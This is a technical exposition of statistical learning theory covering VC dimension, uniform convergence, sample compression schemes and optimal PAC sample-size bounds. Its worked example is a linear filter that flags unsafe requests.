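A class has VC dimension at least d if it shatters some set of d points, however unusual, even if it can't shatter every set of that size. Linear filters in the plane have d = 3, although they can't shatter three points on a line. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes can't shatter the corners of a square with sides parallel to the axes, because a rectangle that contains two opposite corners also contains the other two. Even the sine filter, which has infinite d, can't flag 1, 2 and 4 while leaving out 3. So a developer who finds 22 requests that the linear filter can't shatter hasn't shown that d is at most 21, which would require proving that the filter can't shatter any set of 22.

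The points must also be chosen before the labels. MLweb's informal summary of the sine example reverses this order, although its proof uses the correct one. If the labels came first, even the cutoff filter would appear to have infinite capacity, because one could always place the points to be flagged above the others.

The second mistake is to measure only the final model's class when the training procedure searched a larger one, as with the developer who tried a cutoff on each of the 20 features. The class of cutoffs on one feature has d = 1, but the class of cutoffs on any of the 20 has a higher dimension. Each feature gives at most m + 1 labellings of m points. All features share the two labellings that flag every point or none, so the total is at most 20(m − 1) + 2. For seven points this is 122, which is less than the 2^7 = 128 possible labellings, so d is at most 6. It can equal 6, because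 the 20 features can order six points in ways that together produce all 64 labellings.

The difference is larger when the procedure selects several features. Suppose the developer starts with 640 candidate features and lets the training data decide which 20 to keep. The final filter has the same form as the running example, which has d = 21. For linear rules that use 20 of 640 features, with the threshold fixed at zero, *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression* (2017) gives a VC dimension between 120 and 257. Allowing other thresholds can't lower the VC dimension, so it is still at least 120.

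The lower figure comes from an explicit set of 120 requests. The features are split into 20 blocks of 32, and each block has six requests on which only its features are non-zero. Each feature is 1 or −1 on its block's six requests, and the 32 features and their negatives give all 64 possible sign patterns. Any labelling of the six requests can therefore be produced by one feature in the block with a weight of 1 or −1. Choosing one such feature from each block produces any labelling of the 120 requests with exactly 20 features. *An Approach to One-Bit Compressed Sensing Based on Probably Approximately Correct Learning* (2017) gives the same lower figure and a looser upper figure of 430.

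The upper figure of 257 comes from the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which limits the number of labellings for each choice of 20 features. Multiplying that limit by the number of possible choices gives a limit on the total, and the class can't shatter a set of points that has more possible labellings than this. If the developer chooses the 20 features before seeing the training data, or with a separate sample, the correct figure is 21 again.

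## Why finite VC dimension is enough: uniform convergence and the fundamental theorem

By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the linear filters can label any m requests in only polynomially many ways, which suggests taking the union bound over labellings instead of over the infinitely many filters. With one additional idea, this argument works for every class of finite VC dimension, and it is the hard part of the theorem connecting VC dimension with learning.

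### The fundamental theorem

For rules with two possible labels and a loss of 0 or 1, the fundamental theorem of statistical learning states that the following properties of a class H are equivalent:

- **Finite VC dimension.** There is a largest size d of sets that H shatters.
- **Uniform convergence.** For every ε and δ there is a sample size beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ and whatever the distribution, the training error of every rule in H is within ε of its risk.
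- **Success of ERM.** Every learner that minimizes training error over H is an agnostic PAC learner.
- **Agnostic learnability.** Some learner meets the agnostic definition for H.
- **Realizable learnability.** Some learner meets the realizable definition for H.

The theorem combines the work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis on uniform convergence with that of Blumer and colleagues on learnability. One can prove it by showing that each property in the list implies the next and that the last implies the first.

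Most of the steps are short. Uniform convergence makes ERM succeed by the same three inequalities as for the checklist, since they didn't require the class to be finite. Krapp and Wirth (2024), in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, show that the learner doesn't have to find the exact minimum. If every rule's training error is within ε/4 of its risk, a rule whose training error is within ε/4 of the lowest still meets the target. If every ERM learner succeeds, the class is agnostically learnable, because an ERM learner always exists. The training error on m examples can take only m + 1 values, so some rule attains the lowest. Agnostic learnability includes realizable learnability as a special case.

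Realizable learnability implies finite VC dimension because no learner can succeed if H shatters arbitrarily large sets. The proof belongs with the lower bounds. Krapp and Wirth point out that every hard distribution in this proof is labelled by a rule in H. Assuming that H contains a perfect rule therefore doesn't make any more classes learnable, although it does reduce the number of examples needed.

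That leaves the step from finite VC dimension to uniform convergence, which Kasy (2026), in *Foundations of machine learning*, calls the tricky part.

### The ghost sample

Two filters that label all m training requests the same way have the same training error, but they can have different risks. Grouping filters by how they label the training sample therefore doesn't work directly, since one group can contain infinitely many different gaps between training error and risk. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by replacing the risk with the error on a second sample of m requests. The developer never collects this "ghost" sample, which is used only in the proof.

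Write R̂′(h) for the error of h on the ghost sample. Suppose that the training error of some filter h is off by more than ε. Since the ghost sample is independent of the training sample, h is a fixed rule as far as the ghost sample is concerned. If m is at least 2/ε² (800 for ε = 0.05), then R̂′(h) is within ε/2 of R(h) with probability at least 1/2, by Chebyshev's inequality. In that case the two samples disagree about h by more than ε/2. Therefore

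Pr[ some h has |R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε ] ≤ 2 Pr[ some h has |R̂′(h) − R̂(h)| > ε/2 ].

The right-hand side involves only 2m requests. Filters that label these 2m requests identically have the same error on both samples, so we can sort the filters into at most τ(2m) groups.

Next, we randomize the division into two samples. We pair each training request with the ghost request in the same position. All 2m requests are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping the two members of a pair doesn't change any probabilities. We can therefore imagine drawing the 2m requests first and then tossing a fair coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training sample.

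Once the 2m requests are fixed, only the coins are random. If a filter is right on both requests in a pair or wrong on both, the pair adds nothing to the difference between the filter's two errors. If it is wrong on exactly one, the pair adds 1/m or −1/m with equal probability. For example, if there are 1,000 pairs and the filter makes exactly one mistake on each of 100 of them, the two errors differ by more than 0.025 only if those 100 coins split 63 to 37 or more unevenly, which has a probability of about 1.2%. In general, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a difference above ε/2 by 2 exp(−mε²/8).

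The union bound over the groups multiplies this by τ(2m). It applies because the 2m requests, and so the possible labellings, are fixed before anyone tosses the coins. Together with the factor of 2 from the ghost sample, this gives

Pr[ some h has |R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε ] ≤ 4 τ(2m) exp(−mε²/8).

If d is finite, τ(2m) is at most (2em/d)^d, which grows like a power of m, while the exponential factor shrinks faster than any power of m grows. The bound therefore goes to zero at a rate that doesn't depend on the distribution, which is uniform convergence. If d is infinite, τ(2m) equals 4^m, and the bound is useless for every m.

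For the linear filter, with d = 21 and ε = 0.05, the bound drops below 0.01 at about 845,500 requests. This number is so large partly because the proof is loose. The bound requires on the order of (d/ε²) ln(1/ε) examples, whereas *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) gives d/ε² as the correct order in the worst case.

Some versions of the proof are much worse for calculating a sample size. Kasy states a textbook version that bounds the average of the largest gap and then applies Markov's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, every gap is then at most

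(4 + √ln τ(2m)) / (δ√(2m)).

This is enough to prove the theorem, but δ appears in the denominator instead of inside a logarithm. For the same filter and the same guarantee, it requires about 1.2 billion requests.

In the realizable case the coin tosses do more. Suppose that a rule with risk above ε makes no mistakes on the training sample. If m is at least 8/ε, it makes at least εm/2 mistakes on the ghost sample with probability at least 1/2. For this to happen, the coins must have put every one of those mistakes into the ghost sample, which has probability at most 2^(−εm/2). The chance that any such rule exists is therefore at most

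2 τ(2m) 2^(−εm/2).

As with finite classes, the exponent contains ε instead of ε².

### What a practitioner gets from it

A developer who knows d can use any algorithm that minimizes or nearly minimizes training error over H, and the guarantee holds for every distribution. It doesn't matter how the algorithm searches or which of several equally good filters it returns, so the developer can replace one solver with another without redoing the analysis. There is also no point in looking for a learner that succeeds on every distribution for a class where ERM fails, because the theorem rules this out for two labels.

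Kasy splits the filter's risk into approximation error, which is the lowest risk in the class, and estimation error, which is the excess over it. The theorem bounds only the estimation error. Adding squares and products of features to the linear filter cannot raise the approximation error and may lower it, but it raises d from 21 to 231, which raises the bound on the estimation error.

The theorem also assumes two possible labels and an i.i.d. sample. With infinitely many labels, some classes are learnable even though uniform convergence fails. If an adversary chooses the requests one at a time, a different quantity, the Littlestone dimension, replaces d. A class with finite Littlestone dimension is PAC learnable, but the converse is false. Formal Learning Theory Kernel's *The Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning* gives the cutoff filter as a counterexample, which has VC dimension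 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension.

### When the probabilities are not defined

The proof assumed that the event "some rule in H has a training error far from its risk" has a probability. This is true for a single rule and for any countable collection of rules. But there are uncountably many linear filters, and an uncountable union of events need not have a probability. Proofs for the agnostic setting often assume without comment that it does. Krapp and Wirth examined what the argument requires. They call a class well-behaved if two quantities are measurable, meaning that statements about their size have probabilities. The first is the largest gap between training error and risk over all rules in H, and the second is the largest gap between a rule's errors on two samples, again over all rules in H.

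They also give conditions that are easier to check. A class is well-behaved if it has a countable subset such that, for every rule in the class, there is a sequence of rules from the subset that, on any given point, eventually all give the same label as that rule. Linear filters satisfy this because the filters with rational weights and a rational threshold form such a subset.

Without such a condition, the theorem can fail. Pestov (2011), in *PAC learnability versus VC dimension*, describes an example by Durst and Dudley that relies on the Continuum Hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute. Under this hypothesis, the numbers between 0 and 1 can be ordered so that each has only countably many predecessors. Each rule flags the predecessors of one number. As with ordinary cutoffs, d = 1. If the feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every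 rule flags a set of probability zero. Yet some rule flags every point in any given sample, however large, so uniform convergence fails.

Blumer and colleagues added to this class a rule that flags everything, and considered a learner that returns the smallest set of predecessors containing all the flagged examples. This learner fits every sample perfectly, but when the correct rule flags everything, the rule it returns has risk 1. The guarantee therefore does not hold for every ERM learner. Pestov observed that the class is still learnable, by a learner that tries "flag everything" first. He showed that under Martin's Axiom, which is weaker than the Continuum Hypothesis, every class of finite VC dimension is learnable, provided that each individual rule is measurable.

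*Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) weakens the requirement on the class for the realizable case and checks the main results in the proof assistant Lean. The weaker condition holds whenever the label is a measurable function of the input and the rule's parameters, which covers practically any class that can be written as a formula. A developer can ignore the issue because the filters a computer can store form a finite class.

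### Sample compression

Uniform convergence is a statement about every rule in the class, but a guarantee can also come from the learner itself, if its output depends on only a few of the training examples.

Littlestone and Warmuth introduced sample compression schemes in 1986. A scheme has two parts, a compressor and a reconstructor. The compressor takes a labelled sample that some rule in H fits and keeps at most k of the examples, possibly adding a string of at most b bits. The reconstructor receives only this output and must produce a rule that correctly labels every example in the original sample, including those the compressor dropped. The limits k and b must not depend on the sample size.

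For example, a filter might flag a request when two features both lie in certain ranges, so the flagged region is a rectangle. Say the sample contains five flagged requests, at (2, 5), (3, 1), (4, 4), (5, 7) and (6, 3), and three unflagged ones, at (1, 2), (4, 9) and (7, 6). The compressor keeps the leftmost, lowest, highest and rightmost flagged requests and drops (4, 4) and all the unflagged ones. The reconstructor draws the smallest rectangle around the four remaining points, from 2 to 6 on the first feature and from 1 to 7 on the second.

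The four extreme points are enough for a sample of any size, because the smallest rectangle around them contains every flagged request. That rectangle also lies inside any rectangle that fits the sample, so it contains no unflagged request.

Compression implies generalization because the dropped examples act as a test set. Choose in advance which four positions in the sample to keep, say the 3rd, 17th, 40th and 92nd. The reconstructed rule then depends only on the requests in those positions, and the other m − 4 are fresh. If the rule's risk is above ε, it gets all of them right with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−4). The compressor chooses the positions after seeing the data, but there are only C(m, 4) ways to choose four, and a union bound covers them all. Allowing for smaller sets as well, the probability that a scheme of size k returns a rule with risk above ε is at most

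Σ C(m, i)(1 − ε)^(m−i), summed over i from 0 to k.

A string of at most b bits multiplies this by less than 2^(b+1). For rectangles with k = 4, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 520 requests are enough. The realizable bound from the ghost sample, with d = 4, requires about 2,150 requests.

The compression argument doesn't use VC dimension, and it allows the class to be infinite. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, compare the argument with older bounds that describe each rule by a string of bits. Strings of bounded length can describe only finitely many rules, whereas a single retained example can specify any of infinitely many cutoffs. They also describe how to use a compression scheme when no rule in the class fits the whole sample. The compressor finds a rule with the lowest training error and compresses only the examples that this rule gets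 right. The reconstructed rule then makes no more mistakes on the sample than the best rule in the class.

### Does every learnable class compress?

Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether, conversely, every class of finite VC dimension d has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. In 1995, Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that it does, with size O(d), or at most a constant times d. They showed that every class needs a size of at least d/5, so no smaller order is possible. Warmuth offered $600 for a solution (Bourneuf, Hodor and colleagues, 2026, *Sample Compression Schemes for Balls in Structurally Sparse Graphs*).

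Early general schemes, based on boosting, kept O(d log m) examples, which still grows with the sample size m. For many particular classes, including linear rules, researchers found schemes of size O(d). In 2016, Moran and Yehudayoff gave the first general bound that depends only on d, with a scheme of size 2^O(d). The size can be exponential in d because it depends on the VC dimension of the dual class, in which each point becomes a labelling of the rules. This dual dimension can be nearly as large as 2^(d+1).

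Floyd and Warmuth had also suggested placing each class inside a larger, better structured class known to compress well. In 2024, Chase and colleagues ruled this out as a general method by finding classes for which the larger class must have a VC dimension exponential in d. In October 2026, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* still listed the conjecture as an open problem with an exponential gap.

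Also in 2026, Cai and colleagues published a proof that every class of VC dimension d has a scheme with O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) extra bits. Cogentic, a multi-agent system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, found the proof autonomously. Its prompt was to resolve the conjecture, with no hints about methods. It first found a scheme of size about d^16, then reduced the exponent to 6, to 3 and finally to 2. The run cost about $344. The human authors, who include Warmuth and Moran, then simplified the proof and connected it to earlier work.

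### How the 2026 proof works

Like Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme, the new one reconstructs a weighted majority vote among rules in H. The compressor has to encode both the choice of rules and their weights in a few examples.

**Which rules vote.** A general argument reduces the problem to finite classes, so we can take H to be finite. The compressor and reconstructor use the same arbitrary order of the rules in H, fixed in advance. The compressor selects a set W of sample points. Rules that label W identically form a cell, and only the first rule in each cell, called its representative, votes. The reconstructor can compute the list of representatives from the points in W without their labels, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma the list has at most (|W| + 1)^d rules.

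Suppose some weighting of the representatives puts at most 1/4 of the weight on the wrong label at every sample point. The compressor can't send this weighting directly, so it uses the standard multiplicative weights procedure, starting from equal weights. In each round, it finds the sample point where the current weighting puts the most weight on the wrong label, records that point with its label, and lowers the weight of every representative that mislabels it. After O(d log d) rounds, the average of the weightings puts more than half the weight on the correct label at every sample point. The reconstructor repeats the procedure using the recorded points and gets the same weighted vote.

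Choosing W is the difficult part, because the first rule in a cell may be a bad one. The compressor starts with W empty and all the weight on one rule that fits the sample. In each round it moves weight within the cells towards earlier rules, letting the error at each sample point rise slightly, to at most 1/16 over the whole process. If the representatives ever hold at least 1/4 of the weight, the compressor can discard the other rules. The error among the representatives is then at most (1/16)/(1/4) = 1/4, as the voting step requires.

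A two-player game determines how to move the weight. Each player chooses a permitted distribution over rules and draws a rule from it, and the player whose rule comes earlier in the order wins. At equilibrium, only the limit on errors stops weight from moving further forward. Linear programming duality turns this into a distribution over sample points, where a random point has a good chance of separating two rules that are far apart in the same cell.

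There are then two cases. If cells in which a single rule holds more than half the cell's weight make up at least half of the total, one last batch of points separates each such rule from all the earlier rules in its cell. These rules become representatives, together hold more than 1/4 of the weight, and the process ends. Otherwise, O(d log d) new points split the cells enough to raise the entropy of their weights by more than 1/128 of a bit. (Entropy measures how evenly the weight is spread over the cells.)

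In the second case, the entropy rises by a fixed amount every round, but it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of cells, which is at most d log₂(|W| + 1). This limit grows only logarithmically with |W|, so the process ends within O(d log d) rounds. Each round uses O(d log d) points, for a total of the d² log² d in the theorem.

The result reduces the gap between learning and compression from exponential to roughly a factor of d, but it has no direct use for calculating sample sizes. With the constants in the proof, the limit on W for d = 21 is more than 5.9 trillion points. Even with small constants, the guarantee would require about d²/ε examples, while the best possible PAC bound is of order d/ε. The proof also doesn't limit the time needed to compress or reconstruct. Whether compression to size O(d) is always possible remains open, and no one has found a class with two labels that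 needs more than d labelled examples.

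## Working out the sample size, with and without a perfect hypothesis

For a class of VC dimension d, the best possible sample size is of order

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε

in the realizable setting and

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε²

in the agnostic setting. "Of order" means up to a constant factor that is the same for every class. Compared with the bounds for finite classes, d has replaced ln|H|. For the linear filter (d = 21, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01) the two expressions equal about 512 and 10,240. They aren't guarantees, because the constant factor is missing. But lower bounds show that no learner can beat these rates by more than a constant, so they give a rough idea of what the problem itself demands. If a guarantee asks for far more, the likely reason is the learner or the proof.

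### Why the exponents differ

As with finite classes, if a perfect rule exists, one mistake is enough to reject a rule. A rule with a risk of 0.05 makes at least one mistake on 90 requests with 99% probability. Without a perfect rule, the developer has to compare training errors. On m requests, the training error of a fixed rule with risk p typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/m). With 90 requests and p = 0.30, this is 4.8 percentage points, almost as large as the gap between risks of 0.30 and 0.35. Telling these two risks apart with 99% confidence takes about 1,900 requests.

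Halving the gap to 0.025 raises the 1,900 to about 7,400, while in the realizable case halving ε only raises the 90 to 182.

The loss on one request has variance p(1 − p), where p is the error rate, so the variance is small when p is small. Telling an error rate of 0.01 from one of 0.06 therefore takes only about 250 requests, fewer than the same gap needs when the error rates are near one half. Between the 1/ε rate for a perfect hypothesis and the general 1/ε² rate, the sample size depends on how small the best hypothesis's error is.

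### The linear filter in numbers

Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 that, in the realizable setting, any ERM learner meets the target if m is at least the larger of

(4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε).

For the linear filter this comes to about 26,960 requests, or 53 times 512. Much of the excess comes from the algebra behind the closed formula, which is easier to use but nearly triples the answer. Solving for m numerically brings the ghost-sample bound, 2τ(2m)2^(−εm/2), below 0.01 at about 9,800 requests. Another part of the excess comes from the factor log(1/ε), which some ERM learners need but the best learners don't.

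Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, analysed a learner that avoids this factor. It meets the target if

m ≥ 9.64 (d + ln(2/δ))/ε,

which is about 5,070 requests. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, proves the same formula for any number of labels, with a different dimension that equals d when there are two.

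The base of the logarithm changes the sample size that these formulas give. Pabbaraju writes "log" in a formula taken from Aden-Ali and colleagues, who specify the natural logarithm, and reading it as base 2 would give about 5,520 examples. Blumer and colleagues use base 2 in their formula, where natural logarithms would give about 18,700 examples, fewer than their theorem requires.

For the agnostic setting, Sutherland gives a textbook bound for ERM:

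m ≥ (8/ε²) max{ln(2/δ), 4d ln(32d/ε²)}.

This is about 3.36 million requests, or 330 times 10,240. Here the algebra costs even more. Sutherland derives the formula from the condition

√(2/m) · (√(d(ln m + 1 − ln d)) + √ln(2/δ)) ≤ ε,

which already holds at about 232,000 requests. Solving it on a computer saves the developer more than three million labels.

The condition still contains a ln m that the agnostic rate doesn't. An argument called chaining removes it and shows that ERM attains the rate. No other learner, proper or improper, can improve on ERM in the agnostic setting by more than a constant factor (*Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, 2025). The better rate doesn't give a smaller sample size here, though. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) works out a constant of 60 for the chaining step, and with that constant the bound for the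 filter exceeds 30 million requests. It would beat the condition above only if ln(m/d) reached about 1,800, which is impossible for any real sample.

### Learners that attain the realizable rate

A proper learner can need more examples than an improper one by a logarithmic factor. Suppose there are only 20 possible requests and each rule in the class flags exactly one of them, so d = 1. The correct rule flags a request that never occurs, and the other 19 are equally likely. A proper learner must flag one request, and if it flags any of the 19, its risk is about 5.3%. It can only find the missing request by elimination, which takes about 127 examples for a failure probability of 1%. An improper learner can flag nothing until it sees an unsafe request, and it needs at most 90 examples on any distribution. As the number of possible requests grows and ε shrinks to match, the ratio between the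 two sample sizes grows like log(1/ε).

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, identified which classes have this problem. Their measure, the dual Helly number, is the smallest k such that whenever no rule in the class fits a set of labelled examples, no rule fits some k or fewer of them. It is 20 for the class above, because no rule leaves all 20 requests unflagged, but for any 19 of them, some rule leaves those 19 unflagged. Under general conditions, some proper learner attains the optimal dependence on ε exactly when this number is finite. The number is 22 for linear filters on 20 features.

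For linear filters, the learner can be the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM). Among the filters that fit the sample, it picks the one whose boundary is farthest from the nearest example. At most 21 of the examples determine this boundary, and deleting any of the others leaves it unchanged. The SVM is therefore a sample compression scheme of size 21, and the general compression bound gives a sample size of about 2,400 requests.

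Because deletions don't change the result, a better argument is available. Divide the sample into 42 equal blocks. The 21 decisive examples lie in at most 21 of them, and an SVM trained on those blocks alone returns the same filter, so the other 21 blocks serve as a test set. There are fewer than 4^21 ways to choose the blocks, however large m is. With ℓ = 21, this gives Bousquet and colleagues' bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

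risk < 2(ℓ ln 4 + ln(1/δ))/(m − 2ℓ).

The developer needs 1,391 requests, less than three times 512. The SVM also runs efficiently and returns an ordinary linear filter. The result answered a question that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had raised in 1974.

The known optimal learners for general classes take a majority vote among several rules. Hanneke (2015) gave the first in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, building on work by Hans Simon. Hanneke's learner trains the rules on overlapping parts of the sample, chosen recursively. In 2023 Kasper Green Larsen proved that bagging, an older method that trains each rule on a random resample of the data, is also optimal.

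The learner behind the figure of 5,070 uses the one-inclusion graph, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in the 1980s. To predict the label of a new request x from t labelled ones, it works as follows:

1. List every labelling that rules in H can give to the t requests and x together.
2. Draw an edge between any two labellings that differ on exactly one request.
3. Give each edge a direction so that at most d edges leave any labelling. This is always possible in a class of VC dimension d.
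4. Keep only the labellings that agree with the t known labels. If one remains, predict its label for x. If two remain, an edge joins them, and the prediction is the label at the end it points to.

For the cutoff filter, the labellings form a chain in which each flags one more request than the one before. If every edge points towards the labelling with fewer flags, the predictor is the familiar learner that sets the cutoff at the smallest unsafe example.

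To see why the method works, suppose each of the t + 1 labels is hidden in turn and predicted from the others. A prediction is wrong only if its edge leaves the correct labelling, so at most d predictions are wrong. The new request is equally likely to be in any of the t + 1 positions, so the average risk is at most d/(t + 1). For d = 21, this bound is 5% with 419 examples.

This is only an average, and Aden-Ali and colleagues showed in 2022 that a single predictor of this kind can miss its error target far too often. Their 2023 learner therefore trains one predictor on the first t examples for each t from n/4 to n − 1, where n is the size of the whole sample, and takes a majority vote. The proof tests each predictor on the next example in the sample. The expected number of mistakes is at most about the sum of d/t over this range, or d ln 4, which doesn't grow with n. Starting from the first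 example would give about d ln n, so the bound would again contain a logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average risk of the voters is at most 4.82(d + ln(2/δ))/n. The vote errs only where at least half the voters err, so its risk is at most twice that average, which gives the constant 9.64.

*Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) gives an even simpler optimal learner, which splits the sample into three equal blocks, fits any consistent rule to each and takes the majority vote. The vote errs only where at least two of the rules err. If one rule errs on a sizeable set of requests, another rule's block will contain examples from that set, which that rule gets right, so the two rarely err together. Although the rate is optimal, the constant in the theorem is 10 million, which for the linear filter means about 5.1 billion requests, too many for the guarantee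 to be useful.

### Between a perfect rule and arbitrary labels

Often the best rule is good but not perfect. Write R* for its risk. Mathiasen and colleagues constructed an improper learner whose excess risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

√(R*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n,

which is optimal for every value of R*. The learner doesn't need to know R*. In terms of sample size, the rate is

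(d + ln(1/δ)) · (R*/ε² + 1/ε).

The first term in the second bracket is larger than the other only if R* exceeds ε. So if the best filter errs on 2% of requests and the developer tolerates an excess error of 5%, the rate matches the realizable rate up to a constant factor. The proven constant is again enormous, and for R* = 0.30 the bound requires more than 10^20 requests.

ERM is not quite optimal by this finer standard. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) showed that ERM and every other proper learner can lose a factor of √ln(1/R*) in the error. That means a factor of ln(1/R*) in the sample size, which is 1.2 for R* = 0.30 and 4.6 for R* = 0.01.

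Even when R* is large, learning can be fast if the errors come from noisy labels. Let η(x) be the probability that a request with features x is labelled unsafe. The rule that flags x when η(x) is at least 1/2 has the lowest possible error. The Massart noise condition requires this rule to belong to H and η(x) to differ from 1/2 by at least a fixed γ > 0 for every x.

Suppose annotators mislabel each request with probability 10%, so γ = 0.4 and R* = 0.10. A rule whose risk is 0.05 above the best then disagrees with the best rule on 6.25% of requests. On those requests, the label agrees with the best rule nine times out of ten. Five such requests are enough to tell the two rules apart, since the chance that three or more of the five labels are wrong is 0.9%. A sample of 80 requests contains five of them on average. The sample size again grows like 1/ε, because a rule with risk close to the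 best can disagree with the best rule on only a few requests, so the variance of the comparison is small.

The Tsybakov noise condition also requires the ideal rule to be in H, but allows some requests to be almost undecidable, provided they are rare. For some α between 0 and 1 and some constant c,

Pr[ |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t ] ≤ c · t^(α/(1−α)) for every t > 0.

The optimal sample size is then of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε^(2−α), with a constant that depends on c and α. The exponent α is 1/2 if η(x) passes smoothly through 1/2 at the filter's boundary and requests don't cluster there. At ε = 0.05, the factor 1/ε^1.5 is 89, compared with 20 in the realizable rate and 400 in the agnostic one.

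For twenty years the best upper bound came from an analysis of ERM and had an extra logarithm. Hanneke, Wang and Xu removed it in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) with a learner that divides the requests into regions of increasing noise and returns a rule from H that does nearly as well as possible in each region. They were surprised that this learner is proper, because no proper learner can always attain the optimal rate in the realizable setting.

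Neither condition applies if the true boundary between safe and unsafe requests is curved, even if every label is correct. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, assuming that x fully determines the label but the labelling function may lie outside H. The sample size depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules disagree. If K is finite, a learner that combines ERM with memorizing the training labels needs a sample of order K^(1/3)/ε, ignoring d, δ and logarithms. This improves on the previous bound of K/ε and is the best possible for some classes.

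A rough calculation explains the cube root. Suppose that a share w of all requests is spread evenly over K rare inputs, that slightly more than half of these inputs, a fraction 1/2 + b, have the same label, and that the class contains only "flag them all" and "flag none". Choosing the wrong rule raises the error rate by 2bw. Finding out which label is more common takes about 1/b² rare requests, or 1/(b²w) requests in total. If 2bw is about ε, this total is of order 1/(bε), so a smaller b means more requests are needed. But the learner also memorizes the rare inputs in its sample, including those that the better rule gets wrong. Once b is below about K^(−1/3), memorizing lowers the error rate by more than choosing the wrong rule raises it. At b = K^(−1/3), the total is of order K^(1/3)/ε.

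If K is infinite, as it is for linear filters on real-valued features, the sample size must grow like 1/ε² even with deterministic labels. With 20 yes-or-no features, K is 2^20. The main term of the new bound, including the dependence on d, is K^(1/3)d^(2/3)/ε, which is smaller than d/ε² only when ε is below about 2.7%. At the developer's ε of 5%, assuming deterministic labels does not reduce the sample size.

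### Choosing a bound

Assuming that a perfect filter exists cuts the sample size from 232,000 requests to 1,391, but a training error of zero is little evidence for that assumption when the class is rich. If the labels were coin flips, a linear filter on 20 features could fit 42 typical requests perfectly half of the time. With the squares and products of the features added, d is 231, and the filter would fit 300 random labels almost every time. Ben-David and colleagues note that deep networks can fit completely random labels almost perfectly.

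Zero training error becomes informative when m is much larger than d. The block argument for the SVM requires only that some filter fits the sample, not that a perfect filter exists. Whatever the distribution, there is at most a 1% chance that some linear filter fits all 1,391 requests and the SVM still returns one with a risk above 5%. After seeing zero training error, the developer may rely on the 5% limit but can't conclude that any filter is perfect.

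If no filter fits the sample, the realizable figures no longer apply. The noise conditions could justify a smaller sample than the agnostic bound, but the developer would have to know that the ideal rule is linear and know the value of γ or α, and would rarely have grounds for either. The noise conditions are more useful for explaining why a filter learned faster than the agnostic bound suggests. That leaves the agnostic sample size of 232,000, which guarantees only a limit on how far the learned filter's error exceeds the best filter's. To find out whether the learned filter meets the 5% target, the developer also has to test it on fresh requests.

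## Checking the answer against lower bounds

The figure of 1,391 requests for a perfect linear filter is an upper bound. That many are enough, but a better learner might need fewer, or a better proof might show that fewer suffice. A lower bound is a number of examples below which every learner fails on some distribution. The developer can use it to decide whether to keep looking for a smaller figure and to spot guarantees that are too strong. If a vendor offers the same guarantee for every distribution from 60 labelled requests, the guarantee either is false or depends on an unstated assumption.

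### The no-free-lunch theorem for PAC learning

Suppose a class shatters a set of 2m points. Each point is equally likely to be drawn, and a fair coin toss decides its label. However the coins land, some rule in the class labels every point correctly. A learner receives m examples.

1. The sample contains at most m different points. A fresh point is therefore missing from the sample with probability at least 1/2.
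2. The labels of the missing points are coin tosses unrelated to anything the learner has seen, so it gets each of them wrong with probability 1/2. Averaged over labellings and samples, its risk is at least 1/4.
3. If the average over all labellings is at least 1/4, then for at least one labelling the learner's average risk is at least 1/4. Fix that labelling.
4. Let p be the probability that the risk exceeds 1/8. The risk is at most 1 when this happens and at most 1/8 otherwise, so 1/4 ≤ p + (1 − p)/8, which gives p ≥ 1/7.

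For every learner, there is a perfectly labelled distribution on which the learner's risk after m examples exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. This holds however much computing time the learner uses, and even if it returns a rule outside the class.

A class of infinite VC dimension shatters some set of 2m points for every m, so no sample size is enough for ε = 1/8 and δ = 0.1, and the class is not PAC learnable. This was the missing step in the proof of the fundamental theorem. The distribution on which the learner fails depends on both the learner and m. Sutherland points out that there may be no single distribution on which a given learner keeps failing however large m gets.

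### Wolpert's theorem

In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) gives a different result with the same name. It averages over all possible targets and counts only errors on inputs outside the training set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate it with a small example, adapted here to requests. Three yes-or-no features allow eight different requests. If the developer has labels for six, there are four ways to label the other two. Any filter gets both right under one of these labellings, one right under two, and neither right under the last. If all four are equally likely, every filter has an expected error of 1/2 on the unseen requests, whatever the six known labels are.

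The PAC theorem states that each learner has a bad distribution, on which another learner, one that always returns the correct rule, makes no mistakes. In Wolpert's theorem, by contrast, all learners perform equally well. They include cross-validation, which chooses between algorithms by their error on held-out data, and "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one with the largest error.

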